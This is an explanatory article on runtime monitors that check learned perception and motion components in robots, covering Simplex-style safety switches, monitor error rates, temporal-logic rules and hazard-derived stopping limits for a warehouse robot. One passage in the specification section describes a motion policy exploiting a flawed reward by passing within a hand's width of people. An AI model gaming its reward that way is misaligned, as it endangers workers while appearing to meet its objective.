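# Runtime monitors for learned robot components: defining the limits they check and keeping them independent

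## What a runtime monitor does for a learned robot component

A runtime monitor checks all or part of a robot while it works, and raises an alarm or triggers a safe response when a stated condition no longer holds. Engineers built such monitors for machines with ordinary software long before neural networks became common. Monitors matter more for robots with learned components, which are parts of the software whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it out. Examples include neural networks that find people in camera images or turn sensor readings into movement commands. Both kinds make mistakes far more often than conventional safety software. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, expects error rates to be orders of magnitude higher even for the best of them, and its guidance *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* therefore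 requires the surrounding system to tolerate wrong outputs.

### From sensor to motor

A warehouse robot might carry crates along aisles where people also walk. A learned person detector turns each camera image into a list of people, with a position and a confidence score for each. Other software combines that list with a map and the robot's speed to form a world model, a running estimate of what is around the robot. A conventional planner picks the route. Many times a second, a learned motion policy takes the route and the world model and outputs a speed and a steering angle, which a conventional motor controller converts into currents for the wheel motors. The robot's movement changes the camera's view, and the cycle repeats.

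An error in either learned component travels down this path and can become harder to recognise as it does. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that uncertainty can disappear at each boundary between components, so a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly. Suppose the detector gives a score of 40% to someone half hidden by a pallet, and the world model keeps only detections above 50%. The motion policy then receives a representation of an empty aisle, with no record of the uncertain detection. It can drive as its developers intended for an empty aisle and still hit the person.

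So the robot carries a second sensor, a lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses. The lidar sends its data only to a monitor.

### The four parts of a monitor

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes safety monitors as components that check for violations of specific safety properties and trigger corrective actions. This description has four parts: an observation, a constraint (a checkable condition on what the monitor observes), a verdict on whether the constraint holds, and a safe response if it does not.

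The same survey gives the example of an industrial mobile platform whose safety objective is that it must not collide with a human. No sensor measures that directly, so engineers translate it into a comparison between the platform's braking distance and the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the braking distance of a ground rover as v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its maximum deceleration. A warehouse robot that travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared therefore needs one metre to stop. On every cycle, its monitor reads the speed and the nearest lidar distance, returns a pass if that distance exceeds the braking distance, and otherwise returns a fail and applies full braking. A limit for real use also needs margins for reaction delay and for people who walk towards the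 robot.

Each part allows other choices. A monitor can observe the detector's input images, the network's internal activations, its outputs or a separate sensor. The verdict can be a score with a threshold. The response can be milder than braking. When a source of input data fails, the Safety Critical Systems Club's options include reusing the last good value, substituting a constant safe value, taking a value from another subsystem and declaring the output incorrect. On a moving robot, the last good value quickly becomes outdated. If the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second, a position recorded half a second ago is off by a metre.

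The lidar check is simple, which makes it easier to trust, but a laser return does not distinguish a person from a pallet. Ferreira and colleagues discuss the same problem in a car's emergency braking system, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow a little for a moving vehicle. Stopping for every sensed object is too conservative for a car in traffic, though it is probably acceptable for a slow warehouse robot to stop for pallets in its way. Raw camera pixels do contain the difference between a pedestrian and a vehicle, but a simple rule cannot compare pixels with a braking distance.

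### How a monitor differs from tests, self-tests and supervisors

Before deployment, developers test the robot in recorded and staged situations. The results hold for the conditions that the tests represent. The robot's operating domain is the range of places, light levels, speeds and numbers of people for which developers have shown it to be safe. Test results go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) ties that argument to a given system in a given environment, so a case made for a lit warehouse does not carry over to a loading yard at night. A monitor acts on errors that testing did not find, and sometimes on a departure from the operating domain, such as a failure of the lights. It does not replace the tests, and if the safety case relies on it, it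 needs test evidence of its own.

Hardware self-tests check only whether a device is working. The Safety Critical Systems Club treats them as a way to assess the health of the subsystems that supply data to a learned component. A working camera can pass every self-test while the detector using its images misses a crouching worker. Hardware faults can also cause wrong outputs. Many faults in graphics processors, which often run neural networks, corrupt data with no obvious sign of failure. A monitor that checks the output or the robot's motion may catch the resulting error, whatever its cause.

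A human supervisor can recognise situations that nobody wrote a constraint for, but needs time to react. If a person at a console takes one second to notice a problem and press stop, the warehouse robot travels two metres in that time. People also make errors. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, yet the pump as a whole has to stay safe whatever the patient does. The patient in that design, like the learned component in the robot, is the part that needs checking. Other designs make the human part of the safe response. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, describe a monitor that hands control to an operator when it predicts that the robot's perception will perform poorly.

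### Three ways to arrange the check

The Safety Critical Systems Club sets out three example arrangements under an objective numbered ARC1-5, which asks that the system tolerate incorrect outputs.

One is a validity checker, which is conventional software placed after the learned component. If the checker finds an output incorrect, the component runs again, either on the same input (which helps only if the computation is partly random) or on an adjusted one. The Club likes the simplicity of this but warns that a checker that gives enough protection may also constrain the component too much. A checker on the warehouse detector might reject any frame in which a person vanishes from the middle of an open aisle. It would need an exception for people who step behind a shelf, and every exception creates cases where the checker can miss an error. Re-running also takes time, during which the robot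 is still moving.

Another arrangement runs several different computations in parallel and combines their outputs by a vote or some other rule, as redundant avionics do. Separate versions may be easier to produce with machine learning than with conventional programming, but it is hard to make them different enough, especially when they share a lot of training data. For example, three models trained to detect people using the same daytime images may all miss the same worker in dark clothing, in which case a vote won't catch the error.

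The remaining arrangement puts a learned channel, which performs well but sometimes produces unsafe outputs, beside a conventional channel that is always safe but performs poorly, perhaps very poorly. A safety switch, built in conventional software like the validity checker, selects which channel's output reaches the rest of the system. Much of the evidence for safety must then come from the switch and the conventional channel, which engineers know how to analyse, so the learned channel needs less assurance. In the warehouse robot, the learned channel is the motion policy, the conventional channel is a plain braking routine, and the lidar monitor is the switch.

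The Club offers these as examples and does not rank them. It also concedes that its objectives rest more on theory than on practice and are not yet "proven through use". The published summary of a later edition, the Safety Critical Systems Club's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), mentions no change to the arrangements. A companion document from the same year reports only one removal, of comparisons with other organisations' guidance. The working group's web page still presents the 2022 version.

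### Simplex, the origin of the safety switch

The idea of pairing a capable controller of uncertain reliability with a simple, trusted one goes back to the Simplex architecture, developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to upgrade control software while the plant was running, and their work did not involve learned components. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* describes a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last attempt to change the code had taken the whole process down.

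The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output. Copies share the same design errors, so replication does not protect against a bad program. It also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the computers, the old majority outvotes the new version. If they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex allows two controllers to give quite different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same safety requirements. Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (those with damage or injury) and hazardous states between the two. A trusted safety controller takes over before the plant reaches a mishap state.

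Sha later explained the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast sorting routine that they cannot verify and a slow one that they can. They run the fast one, prevent it from adding or altering items, and check that its output is in order, which takes far less work than proving the routine correct. If the check fails or time runs out, the slow routine sorts the items instead, so the result is always correct and usually produced quickly.

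This form of the check doesn't work for a robot, because "the right steering command" has no exact definition, as "sorted" does. Simplex instead checks where a command leads. In the version that Phan and colleagues describe, a decision module looks one time step ahead. It hands control to the baseline controller if the command would take the system out of the recoverable states, which are those from which the baseline can still prevent harm. The warehouse monitor therefore checks whether the robot could still stop after swerving left, without having to determine whether the policy was right to swerve. In the original architecture, the baseline then kept control for good, but some later variants, including that of Phan and colleagues, hand it back.

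In an early demonstration, Sha and colleagues let audience members insert arbitrary bugs into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and they report that control could improve but not degrade. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a deposition process in semiconductor manufacturing. Sha also sees the principle in the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on control laws from the 747. The aircraft should stay within the limits that the second controller can handle. In all these cases engineers can measure the machine's state well and know its physics. Phan and colleagues do use a neural network as the main controller, but they also assume that the controllers have access to the full state. A warehouse robot's lidar cannot detect what is around the end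 of a shelf, so the guarantee is weaker where a person may step out. Zheng and colleagues still build the runtime layer of their 2026 research agenda on Simplex.

### False alarms, missed violations and coverage

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an intervention when no hazard is present, and a missed violation is a hazardous situation that the monitor doesn't catch or responds to too late to prevent harm. Coverage is the probability that the monitor detects and averts a hazardous situation once it has arisen. The table sorts 1,000 invented encounters between the warehouse robot and an object in its path.

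| | Hazard present | No hazard present |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor intervenes in time | Hazard averted: 36 | False alarm: 48 |
| Monitor does not intervene, or intervenes too late | Missed violation: 4 | Normal work: 912 |

Coverage here is 36 out of 40, or 90%. The monitor intervenes in only 5% of harmless encounters (48 of 960), but these false alarms make up more than half of its interventions (48 of 84) because harmless encounters are much more common. Warehouse staff would find the monitor mainly a nuisance. Doubling the required distance would probably turn some of the four misses into timely stops and add many more needless stops.

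Two points of terminology cause confusion. First, the meaning of "false positive" depends on what is being tested. The Safety Critical Systems Club uses it for an unfamiliar input that a checker wrongly accepts, which is a failure to raise an alarm. Second, a wrong output from a learned component is not necessarily a hazard. Ferreira and colleagues cite work on an autonomous vehicle whose learned obstacle detector made errors that mattered only at certain speeds and distances. If the warehouse detector misses a person thirty metres away and the monitor brakes, the monitor has detected a real error, but the alarm is still false by the definition above.

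### Milliseconds on one robot, months across a fleet

All of this happens within a few control cycles on a single machine. For a version of Simplex that runs on three computers, Sha and colleagues state that once a violation by the controller in charge is detectable, that controller loses command within twice the longest sampling period in the group. If that period is 20 milliseconds, the limit is 40 milliseconds, in which the warehouse robot travels eight centimetres.

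Other changes happen far too slowly for such a check to detect. Suppose the tyres on 200 of these robots wear smooth over six months. Each robot still almost always stops in time, and each verdict looks normal on its own. Across the fleet, however, the average stopping distance increases and emergency stops become more frequent. Such a gradual change in the inputs, the environment or the robot's behaviour after deployment is called drift. To detect it, the operator has to keep records from every robot, compare them over weeks or months, and set a trigger in advance, which is the value of a tracked measure at which someone must investigate or act. The operator also responds more slowly, with an inspection, new tyres or a lower speed limit for the whole fleet.

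## Why it is hard to say what a learned component must not do

A runtime monitor can test a constraint only after someone has written it down. For conventional software, the constraint usually comes from a specification, a statement of the required behaviour that is precise enough to check. The warehouse robot's motor controller, for example, is required to keep the current within a stated range and reach the commanded speed within a stated time. The robot's person detector and motion policy have no such specification. This is due to several separate difficulties, and a monitor that copes with one can still fail on another.

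### Nobody could write the behaviour down

The developers might require the detector to "detect every person". A colleague would understand this instruction, but it does not specify whether a boot visible under a pallet counts as a person, how soon the detector must report someone who enters the image, or how accurate the position must be. Engineers could settle these points one by one. They still could not write a rule for which arrangements of pixel values show a person, which is why they turned to machine learning.

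Training replaces the missing rule with examples. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe the hope that a system that works on its training examples will also work on all similar ones. But "similar" has no definition either. Ferreira and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that learned from summer images and then must detect people in winter clothes. A human would recognize these people easily, but they look unlike the people in the training set. The same could happen in a warehouse when staff put on hooded jackets for the cold store. In another of their cases, a dog crosses the road in front of a network with no category for dogs, so none of its possible answers is correct.

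The motion policy has a similar gap. Developers usually convey the behaviour they want through demonstrations or a reward function, which scores the robot's actions numerically. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, warn that a policy can then exploit flaws in the reward or fit the demonstrations too closely. A policy that earns points for each crate delivered and loses them for each collision might learn to pass within a hand's width of people, since near misses lose no points. A warehouse manager would not accept this, so a monitor cannot simply reuse the reward function as its constraint.

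It is easier to say what the whole robot must do than what a learned component must not do. One of the Safety Critical Systems Club's objectives reads "Acceptably safe behaviour for the platform is defined", where the platform is the complete machine. Zheng and colleagues observe that safety requirements concern objects, their positions and how they change over time, whereas a network works with pixels and internal numerical features. "The robot must not hit a person" is a usable requirement for the whole machine, but it does not specify which outputs of the detector are acceptable.

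### The true answer is missing during operation

Before deployment, people label the test images, and a program counts the detector's mistakes by comparing its outputs with the labels. Once the robot is working in the warehouse, nobody labels the images. If the detector returns an empty list, the monitor has the image and that list, but no correct list to compare it with.

The detector's confidence score cannot replace a stated limit, because networks can be wrong with high confidence. Ferreira and colleagues argue that a monitor would in theory need only an accurate measure of the network's uncertainty. However, provably accurate methods are too slow for real-time use, and the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems. Checking for unfamiliar inputs cannot replace such a measure either, because a network can get a familiar image wrong and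 an unfamiliar one right.

### Errors and hazards do not coincide

Even a monitor that detected every classification error could brake at the wrong times, because some errors are harmless. Suppose the warehouse detector reports a person as a forklift. The mistake changes nothing if the robot stops for both, but it halves the person's clearance if the robot keeps two metres away from people and one metre away from forklifts. Ferreira and colleagues describe Classification Failure Mode Effects Analysis, a method in which engineers work through such confusions and assess how severe the resulting control actions would be. The severity depends on what the rest of the robot does with the detector's output, so it can change when someone updates the motion policy, even if the detector stays the same.

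Hazards also arise when every component has done its job, as when a worker steps out from behind a shelf 0.8 metres ahead of a robot. The detector had reported nobody because nobody was visible, and the policy was driving at 2 metres per second, as its developers intended for an empty aisle. The robot needs a metre to stop, so it hits the worker at about 0.9 metres per second even if it brakes at once. Comparing the components' outputs with the truth would not have raised an alarm in time. A speed limit near the ends of shelves would have helped, but engineers would have to study the warehouse rather than the network to find that it was needed.

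Some hazards involve no collision. Bloomfield and Rushby mention dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. A warehouse robot that correctly brakes for a pallet still creates a hazard if it then blocks a fire exit.

### The right limit depends on the situation

The robot's one-metre braking distance assumes a dry floor. If spilled water halves the available deceleration, the distance doubles. Engineers can calculate this kind of change once they know its cause, but how the robot should respond can also depend on what people are doing. In a main aisle, it should slow down for a person two metres ahead who is walking towards it. At a packing station, staff stand two metres from the robot's path all day, and it has to get past them.

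A fixed distance works badly here. If the monitor brakes for anything within three metres, the robot never gets past the packing station, and staff will soon look for a way to switch the monitor off. If the limit is one metre and the monitor and brakes together take 0.2 seconds to react, the robot covers 0.4 metres before it starts to slow. It then has 0.6 metres left to brake in, and hits a stationary person at about 1.3 metres per second. A limit of 1.4 metres is just enough to avoid hitting someone standing still, but not someone walking towards the robot.

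Bloomfield and Rushby suggest replacing the single guard (their word for a monitor that can intervene) with several simple ones. Each would cover a narrow set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD, from operational design domain (ODD), the car industry's usual term for an operating domain. In traffic, one guard could use a forward-looking radar to trigger emergency braking. On a highway, another could use cameras with conventional image processing to detect hazards further ahead and reduce the speed. A separate detector would recognise the conditions and select the guard.

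That detector has to be trustworthy too, because a wrong choice could apply the loose limit where people need the tight one. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is fairly simple and that conventional software might manage it. In a warehouse, the detector could often choose the limit from zones on a map, though a map does not show spilled water. Ferreira and colleagues also see promise in monitors built for particular regions of a system's state space, but in 2024 they knew of no work that had explored this for learned components.

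### Writing rules in a formal language

Engineers still write rules despite these difficulties, and formal languages at least remove ambiguity from the wording. Manganaris and colleagues explain one such language, linear-time temporal logic. A system moves through a sequence of states, each labelled with the simple statements that are true in it, and the logic combines these labels with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their example is a robot in an office building that must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once.

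A monitor can catch the robot breaking the conference-room rule, because a single bad state is enough. It can never catch a failure to visit the break room, since the robot might still go there later. A deadline solves this. Signal temporal logic, an extension for measured quantities, adds time intervals and numerical thresholds. A rule for the warehouse robot could then look like this:

□ ( d < 2 ⇒ ◇[0,1] v < 0.5 )

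Here d is the distance to the nearest person in metres and v is the robot's speed in metres per second. The box means "always" and the diamond means "at some moment within the interval", here between zero and one second from now. The formula means that whenever a person is less than two metres away, the robot's speed must fall below 0.5 metres per second within one second. The logic also measures the margin by which the robot satisfied or broke a rule, so engineers can spot a robot that keeps coming close to the limit.

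This rule is better suited to reviewing logs than to triggering the brakes. The monitor cannot report a violation until the second has passed, by which time a robot that failed to slow has travelled two metres. The rule also assumes that d, the distance to the nearest person, is correct. If the learned detector supplies d and misses that person, the monitor will report no violation.

*Runtime Monitoring for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, a 2015 doctoral thesis, offers patterns to help engineers translate informal requirements into a formal language. It deals with systems that contain purchased components whose code the monitoring engineers may be unable to inspect or change, so the monitor works from outside. An engineer who has to monitor a neural network is in much the same position. The thesis demonstrates the monitor on test logs and on a real-time replay of traffic from a system's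 network bus.

In the same year, engineers applied this approach to an autonomous research vehicle without adding anything to its control software. Their monitor read data from the vehicle's internal network, converted it into true-or-false statements and checked these against rules with time limits. In logs from the vehicle's tests, it detected violations of several safety requirements. This is evidence that a monitor can find violations without access to a component's code. Because the evaluation used recorded data, it does not show whether the monitor would have prevented an accident.

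A violation in a log can also mean that the rule is wrong, and someone has to examine the case to find out. Suppose a rule for the warehouse robot requires a commanded speed of zero whenever the lidar measures an obstacle within one metre. The command lags the measurement by one 50-millisecond control cycle, so every correct stop briefly breaks the rule. Engineers could allow a delay of 0.1 seconds, which removes these false alarms but also lets the robot travel another 20 centimetres. If floating dust then causes isolated lidar returns, they could require three scans in a row to agree, which adds another 0.1 seconds and 20 centimetres. After a few repairs like these, the rule matches the robot's normal behaviour well, but it may no longer leave enough room to stop.

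Schirmer (2026) shows how to derive rules for monitoring autonomous systems, such as unmanned aircraft, from aviation safety documents, and presents methods for analysing these systems' log files after operation. The thesis also extends behaviour trees, a common way to break a robot's task into smaller steps, with temporal formulas, so that engineers can add monitoring to robots that already use such trees. Aviation has the advantage that many requirements are already written down. These documents can provide limits such as a minimum altitude, but not a definition of what a person looks like in a camera image.

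### The objection that a complete checker makes learning unnecessary

These difficulties lead to a more general objection to monitoring learned components, which has four steps:

1. A monitor that catches every wrong output must be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones for every input.
2. The person detector's output is right only if it lists everyone in view, so its monitor has to establish who is in view.
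3. Software that can establish who is in view can produce the list itself.
4. If engineers could build that software conventionally, they would use it as the detector and would not need a learned one. If they have to train it, it lacks a specification too and needs a monitor of its own.

A complete monitor would therefore either replace the learned component or have the same problems. There are three main responses to this difficulty, and each works better for some components than others.

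**Checking can be easier than producing.** If this reply is right, step 3 is false. The standard example is Sha's sorting program, in which a quick check of the order makes up for an unverified sorting routine. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same point about AI systems that generate plans, schedules, software code or physical designs. Analysis tools or simulators can often examine the output, regardless of how the system produced it. The warehouse robot's planner may have to compare thousands of possible routes to find a short one, but a program can check that a proposed route avoids the shelves by following it across the map once.

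With person detection, the reply works for false detections but fails for missed people, the errors most likely to injure someone. If the detector reports a person four metres ahead, a monitor can check whether the lidar has a return from that spot. To check that the detector missed nobody, the monitor has to search the rest of the scene for people, which is the detector's own job.

A monitor can check a necessary condition for correct output without a full specification, although it will not catch every wrong output. Nobody in a warehouse moves faster than 10 metres per second, so a person's reported position should not jump by more than half a metre between two images taken 50 milliseconds apart. A larger jump proves that something is wrong, and the monitor can detect it without a definition of "person".

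Passing such a test proves much less. A detector that misses a worker in dark clothing in every image produces a consistently empty list. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more elaborate check with the same weakness, in which the robot's world model predicts what the sensors should report next and a large mismatch prompts a closer look. Suppose the perception software cannot see white trucks against clouds. The model then contains no white truck and predicts none, the software reports none, and the check finds no mismatch before the collision. Using different sensors and checking more conditions would catch more errors, but a blind spot shared by all of them can still go undetected.

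**A monitor can guard against the hazard instead of checking the output.** It then doesn't have to establish who is in view. The warehouse robot's lidar check works this way, since it doesn't use the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check this, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the aircraft strays. They think similar "virtual cages" would suit many robots.

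Designers can sometimes change the job to make such a guard possible. A driverless shuttle on its own track does not need sophisticated perception, and a warehouse could likewise reserve some aisles for robots.

This reply only works if the monitor can measure the hazard without learned perception. Where people and robots share an aisle, the lidar check uses "something is within braking distance" as a substitute for "a person is in danger", so the robot will brake for loose plastic wrap hanging from a pallet. If the lidar scans a horizontal plane near the floor, it will also miss a worker leaning down from a ladder. Better sensor placement might solve the ladder problem, but the monitor would probably need a learned component to tell plastic wrap from a sleeve, and that brings back step 4.

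The objection does refute the claim that a conventional monitor can catch every error of a person detector. But a safety case can still rely on a partial monitor if it states which hazards the monitor covers.

### Perception is the hardest case

Bloomfield and Rushby explain why perception is harder to guard than action. They divide an autonomous system into a perception part, which builds a world model, and an action part, which uses the model to decide what to do. Conventional software can often check a proposed action against the world model. But if learned perception built the model, the check is only as good as the model, and "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If the warehouse detector misses a worker, a guard that reads the same world model will approve a path through that worker, even if the guard's code has no bugs.

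Bloomfield and Rushby separate systems whose guards use no machine learning, which engineers can assure by established methods, from systems whose guards depend on it. To assure learned perception to the same standard, engineers would need to state what the world model should represent and how accurately, identify which inaccuracies could cause harm, and show that the implementation meets the resulting requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby say that typically none of this has been done, although some research on it has begun.

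One possible solution is a guard with a much simpler world model that conventional software can build, such as the automatic emergency braking in many cars. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this is enough. They cite data on 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers, which fall into 37 categories, and forward collisions account for only some of them. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that current emergency braking systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and of no use against sideways collisions at intersections.

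They also present the contrary view that a small set of simple guards might suffice, because a car can essentially only brake or swerve in the last second, however varied the causes of accidents are. Engineers would still have to show that the guards will always trigger the right response. This argument seems stronger for the slow warehouse robot, which can usually just stop.

The other option is to give the guard its own learned perception and try to make that perception trustworthy. Much research aims at robustness, meaning that small changes in the input should not abruptly change the output. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, as of 2024 the techniques that guarantee robustness scaled only to relatively simple systems, and not to the object detector of a self-driving car. They add that robustness is not the property that matters most. A detector can be robust and still miss the same worker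 under every small change to the image.

Accurate perception also depends on how the system combines its sensors. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car's radar classified her as a vehicle 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its lidar then alternated between classifying her as "other" and as a vehicle, before classifying her as a bicycle, as unknown and, with 1.2 seconds left, as a bicycle again. Because the labels kept changing, the tracking software never established a path for her. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the car combined its sensors in a particularly poor way and that developers now use better methods, but they say nobody knows how to assure those methods either. A monitor that ignored the labels and followed only the position of a solid object would have avoided this particular failure.

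So designers have to choose between simple guards, which can be assured but intervene crudely, and guards with learned perception, which intervene more acceptably but cannot be assured. In 2026, Zheng and colleagues still write that perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty in a world model. They want perception components to report "unknown" when their inputs or their uncertainty go beyond agreed bounds, so that later software does not treat a guess as a fact. This does not help when a component is confidently wrong.

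Bloomfield and Rushby propose using both types of guard in layers, as nuclear power stations do. There, a limitation system steps in before conditions become serious, and an assured shutdown system backs it up. In a car, a safety system with learned perception would handle most problems smoothly, and a simple emergency guard would act only if that failed. They describe a car whose main system identifies a cardboard box ahead and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard would detect only an obstruction and brake hard, but the safety system, which also detects an obstruction, could have changed lanes before then.

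In this design, the assurance comes from the simple guard, and the learned layer only has to keep the guard's interventions rare enough to tolerate. The guard must still recognise every hazard that gets past the learned layer, and it is still doubtful that a guard could do this for a car on open roads. The warehouse robot is an easier case because it can stop within about a metre, and stopping for an empty cardboard box usually just delays a delivery.

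## Deriving limits on motion from hazards

To get a limit they can defend in a safety case, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work towards a number that software can test. The braking distance v²/(2a) does not account for the monitor's reaction time or the obstacle's movement.

### From a mission to a list of hazards

SMOF (Safety Monitoring Framework), developed at the French research laboratory LAAS-CNRS, is one method for deriving these limits. It starts from a hazard analysis and uses formal verification tools to generate the monitor's rules. In *SMOF* (2018), Machin, Guiochet, Waeselynck and colleagues applied it to a mobile robot arm that works alongside people. In *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (2019), Masson applied it to a robot from the company Sterela that measures the brightness of runway lamps at night, and recorded where the method failed.

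The hazard analysis began with diagrams showing the mission as messages between the operator and the robot. Analysts then applied a fixed list of guide words to each part of the diagrams. For example, applying "other than" to the message that loads a map gives the deviation "the operator loads the wrong map", after which the robot might drive through a prohibited area. The diagrams contained 47 messages and 24 conditions, which produced 1,623 possible deviations. Analysts could interpret 226 of these and found a harmful effect for 97, from which they identified ten hazards.

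The monitor could address only four of the ten hazards: dangerous speed, being unable to clear the runway, entering a prohibited zone and hitting an obstacle. Operating rules covered five others. For example, the control tower has to confirm which runway the robot will check. Mechanical design dealt with the last, debris falling from the robot. The method is systematic, but it applies guide words only to what the diagrams show, so it would miss a second robot crossing the runway if nobody had drawn one.

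The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the robot's decisions. It describes each hazardous scenario by an operating situation, a state of the environment and a decision. In one example, a robot is following a planned path, there is a static object in the path, and the robot keeps its speed and direction. The description leaves out what the robot believed about its surroundings, because a false belief is only a possible cause of the failure. This suits a robot with learned components, because the scenario is the same whether the warehouse robot's detector missed a worker or its motion policy kept the robot moving despite the detection.

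### Stating what the whole robot must do

Hawkins and colleagues use these scenarios to develop a safe operating concept, which specifies safe behaviour for the complete robot. It contains a definition of "sufficiently safe" and a set of safety requirements. It may also include reduced operating domains, which are tighter conditions for particular circumstances. For instance, a driverless shuttle whose long-range sensors fail may continue at low speed to a place where passengers can get out. Version 1.1 of the guidance, from July 2026, mainly revised the verification stage, so this part has probably changed little since 2022.

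The requirements describe behaviour that someone could observe from outside. For example, a car must keep enough distance to react if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. That distance depends on assumptions about braking performance and road friction, and Hawkins and colleagues want developers to validate those assumptions and record them in the safety case. Requirements on the car's brakes come later, once engineers have a design to analyse.

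A requirement for the warehouse robot could read: "While the robot is moving, when a person is in its path, the robot shall stop before reaching them." Engineers still have to decide how fast that person might be moving, because a limit that covers someone sprinting would be much larger than one that covers someone strolling. That decision has to come from the definition of "sufficiently safe", not from physics, and such definitions are hard to agree on. Hawkins and colleagues cite a UK Law Commission consultation that offered three possible standards for self-driving cars, such as "safer than the average human driver", none of which won a majority.

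### From a requirement to a safety invariant

SMOF turns each hazard the monitor must handle into a safety invariant, a logical formula that must always hold. The formula may use only observable variables, which are quantities the monitor can measure. The method treats any state that breaks the invariant as catastrophic and irreversible. For the runway robot, Masson counted contact with an obstacle as catastrophic only while the robot was moving, since an operator may safely approach and touch a stationary robot.

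Some hazards don't translate directly into limits on motion. For example, the lamp robot must not be on the runway if an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The original plan was for the robot to drive itself away, but engineers would have had to certify its navigation, battery, sensors and motors for that journey. Masson proposed that a person fetch the robot instead, which works if the operator knows where it is. The robot reports its position by radio, and she assumed these reports were correct. The invariant became "the robot must not move if the communication is not operational", because a robot that stops as soon as the link fails stays close to its last reported position.

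This change replaced something the monitor could not guarantee with two things it could observe, the state of the link and the robot's speed. It also gave the operator a new task. Masson notes that this step has no established method and relies on the engineer's expertise.

Next, engineers add a margin. For a speed limit, SMOF divides the possible speeds into safe, warning (just under the limit) and catastrophic ranges. The robot cannot go from safe to catastrophic without passing through the warning range, so the monitor brakes there. The margin has to cover the worst case for the machine's physics and for the monitor's detection and reaction time.

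The formal model contains only the three ranges, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A model checker, a program that explores every possible sequence of states, can prove that braking in range 1 prevents the robot from reaching range 2, but not that the margin is large enough in metres. Sterela's engineers calculated their stopping threshold separately, assuming that pedestrians walk at about 5 kilometres per hour.

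### Calculating the stopping distance

Suppose the warehouse robot carries a tall stack of crates. It drives at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at only 1.0 metre per second squared, so that the stack does not topple. It takes 0.3 seconds from the moment an obstacle comes within the limit until the brakes act. The robot then needs

v·t + v²/(2a) = 1.5 × 0.3 + 1.5²/(2 × 1.0) = 0.45 + 1.125 = 1.575 metres

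to stop. This takes 1.8 seconds, made up of 0.3 seconds of delay and 1.5 seconds of braking. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second for that whole time, they cover another 2.88 metres. The monitor must then start its response when they are 4.455 metres apart.

Each of these inputs is uncertain. The table shows how the required distance grows under less favourable assumptions.

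| Assumption | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1.6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Values as above | 1.575 m | 4.455 m |
| Dusty floor reduces braking to 0.8 m/s² | 1.856 m | 5.336 m |
| Delay increases to 0.5 s | 1.875 m | 5.075 m |
| Lidar reads 0.1 m too far | 1.675 m | 4.555 m |
| All three together | 2.256 m | 6.056 m |

Weaker braking adds 28 centimetres to the required separation from a person standing still but 88 centimetres for someone walking, because the person keeps walking during the extra braking time. An error in the lidar reading increases the required separation only by the size of the error.

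The monitor also has to be able to detect a person at that distance. If a shelf blocks the lidar's view beyond 2 metres, the robot has to drive slowly enough that the required distance is at most 2 metres. With the original braking and delay, and a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the robot can drive at no more than about 0.68 metres per second.

### Checking that the robot can still do its job

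A limit of 4.455 metres makes a narrow aisle almost unusable. If a worker is picking goods from a shelf halfway along, the robot stops more than four metres away and waits until the worker leaves. It could instead slow down as it gets closer, since a slower robot needs less room. By the same formula, its permitted speed is about 0.26 metres per second when the worker is one metre away. At that speed, a 20-metre aisle takes 77 seconds instead of 13. If the aisle leaves half a metre between the robot and the worker, the permitted speed falls to about one centimetre per second.

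Using a lower walking speed in the calculation would change the safety requirement to suit the schedule. Hawkins and colleagues describe the alternatives of restricting where the robot operates, what it does, or both. For example, the warehouse could send robots into narrow aisles only when nobody is working there. The robots would do less, but the limit would still protect people.

SMOF checks for this kind of problem with a formal requirement called permissiveness. A tool that tested only safety would accept a monitor that always applies the brakes. By default, SMOF also requires that the robot can get from any non-catastrophic state to any other. A weaker version requires only that the robot can reach each of these states from its starting state.

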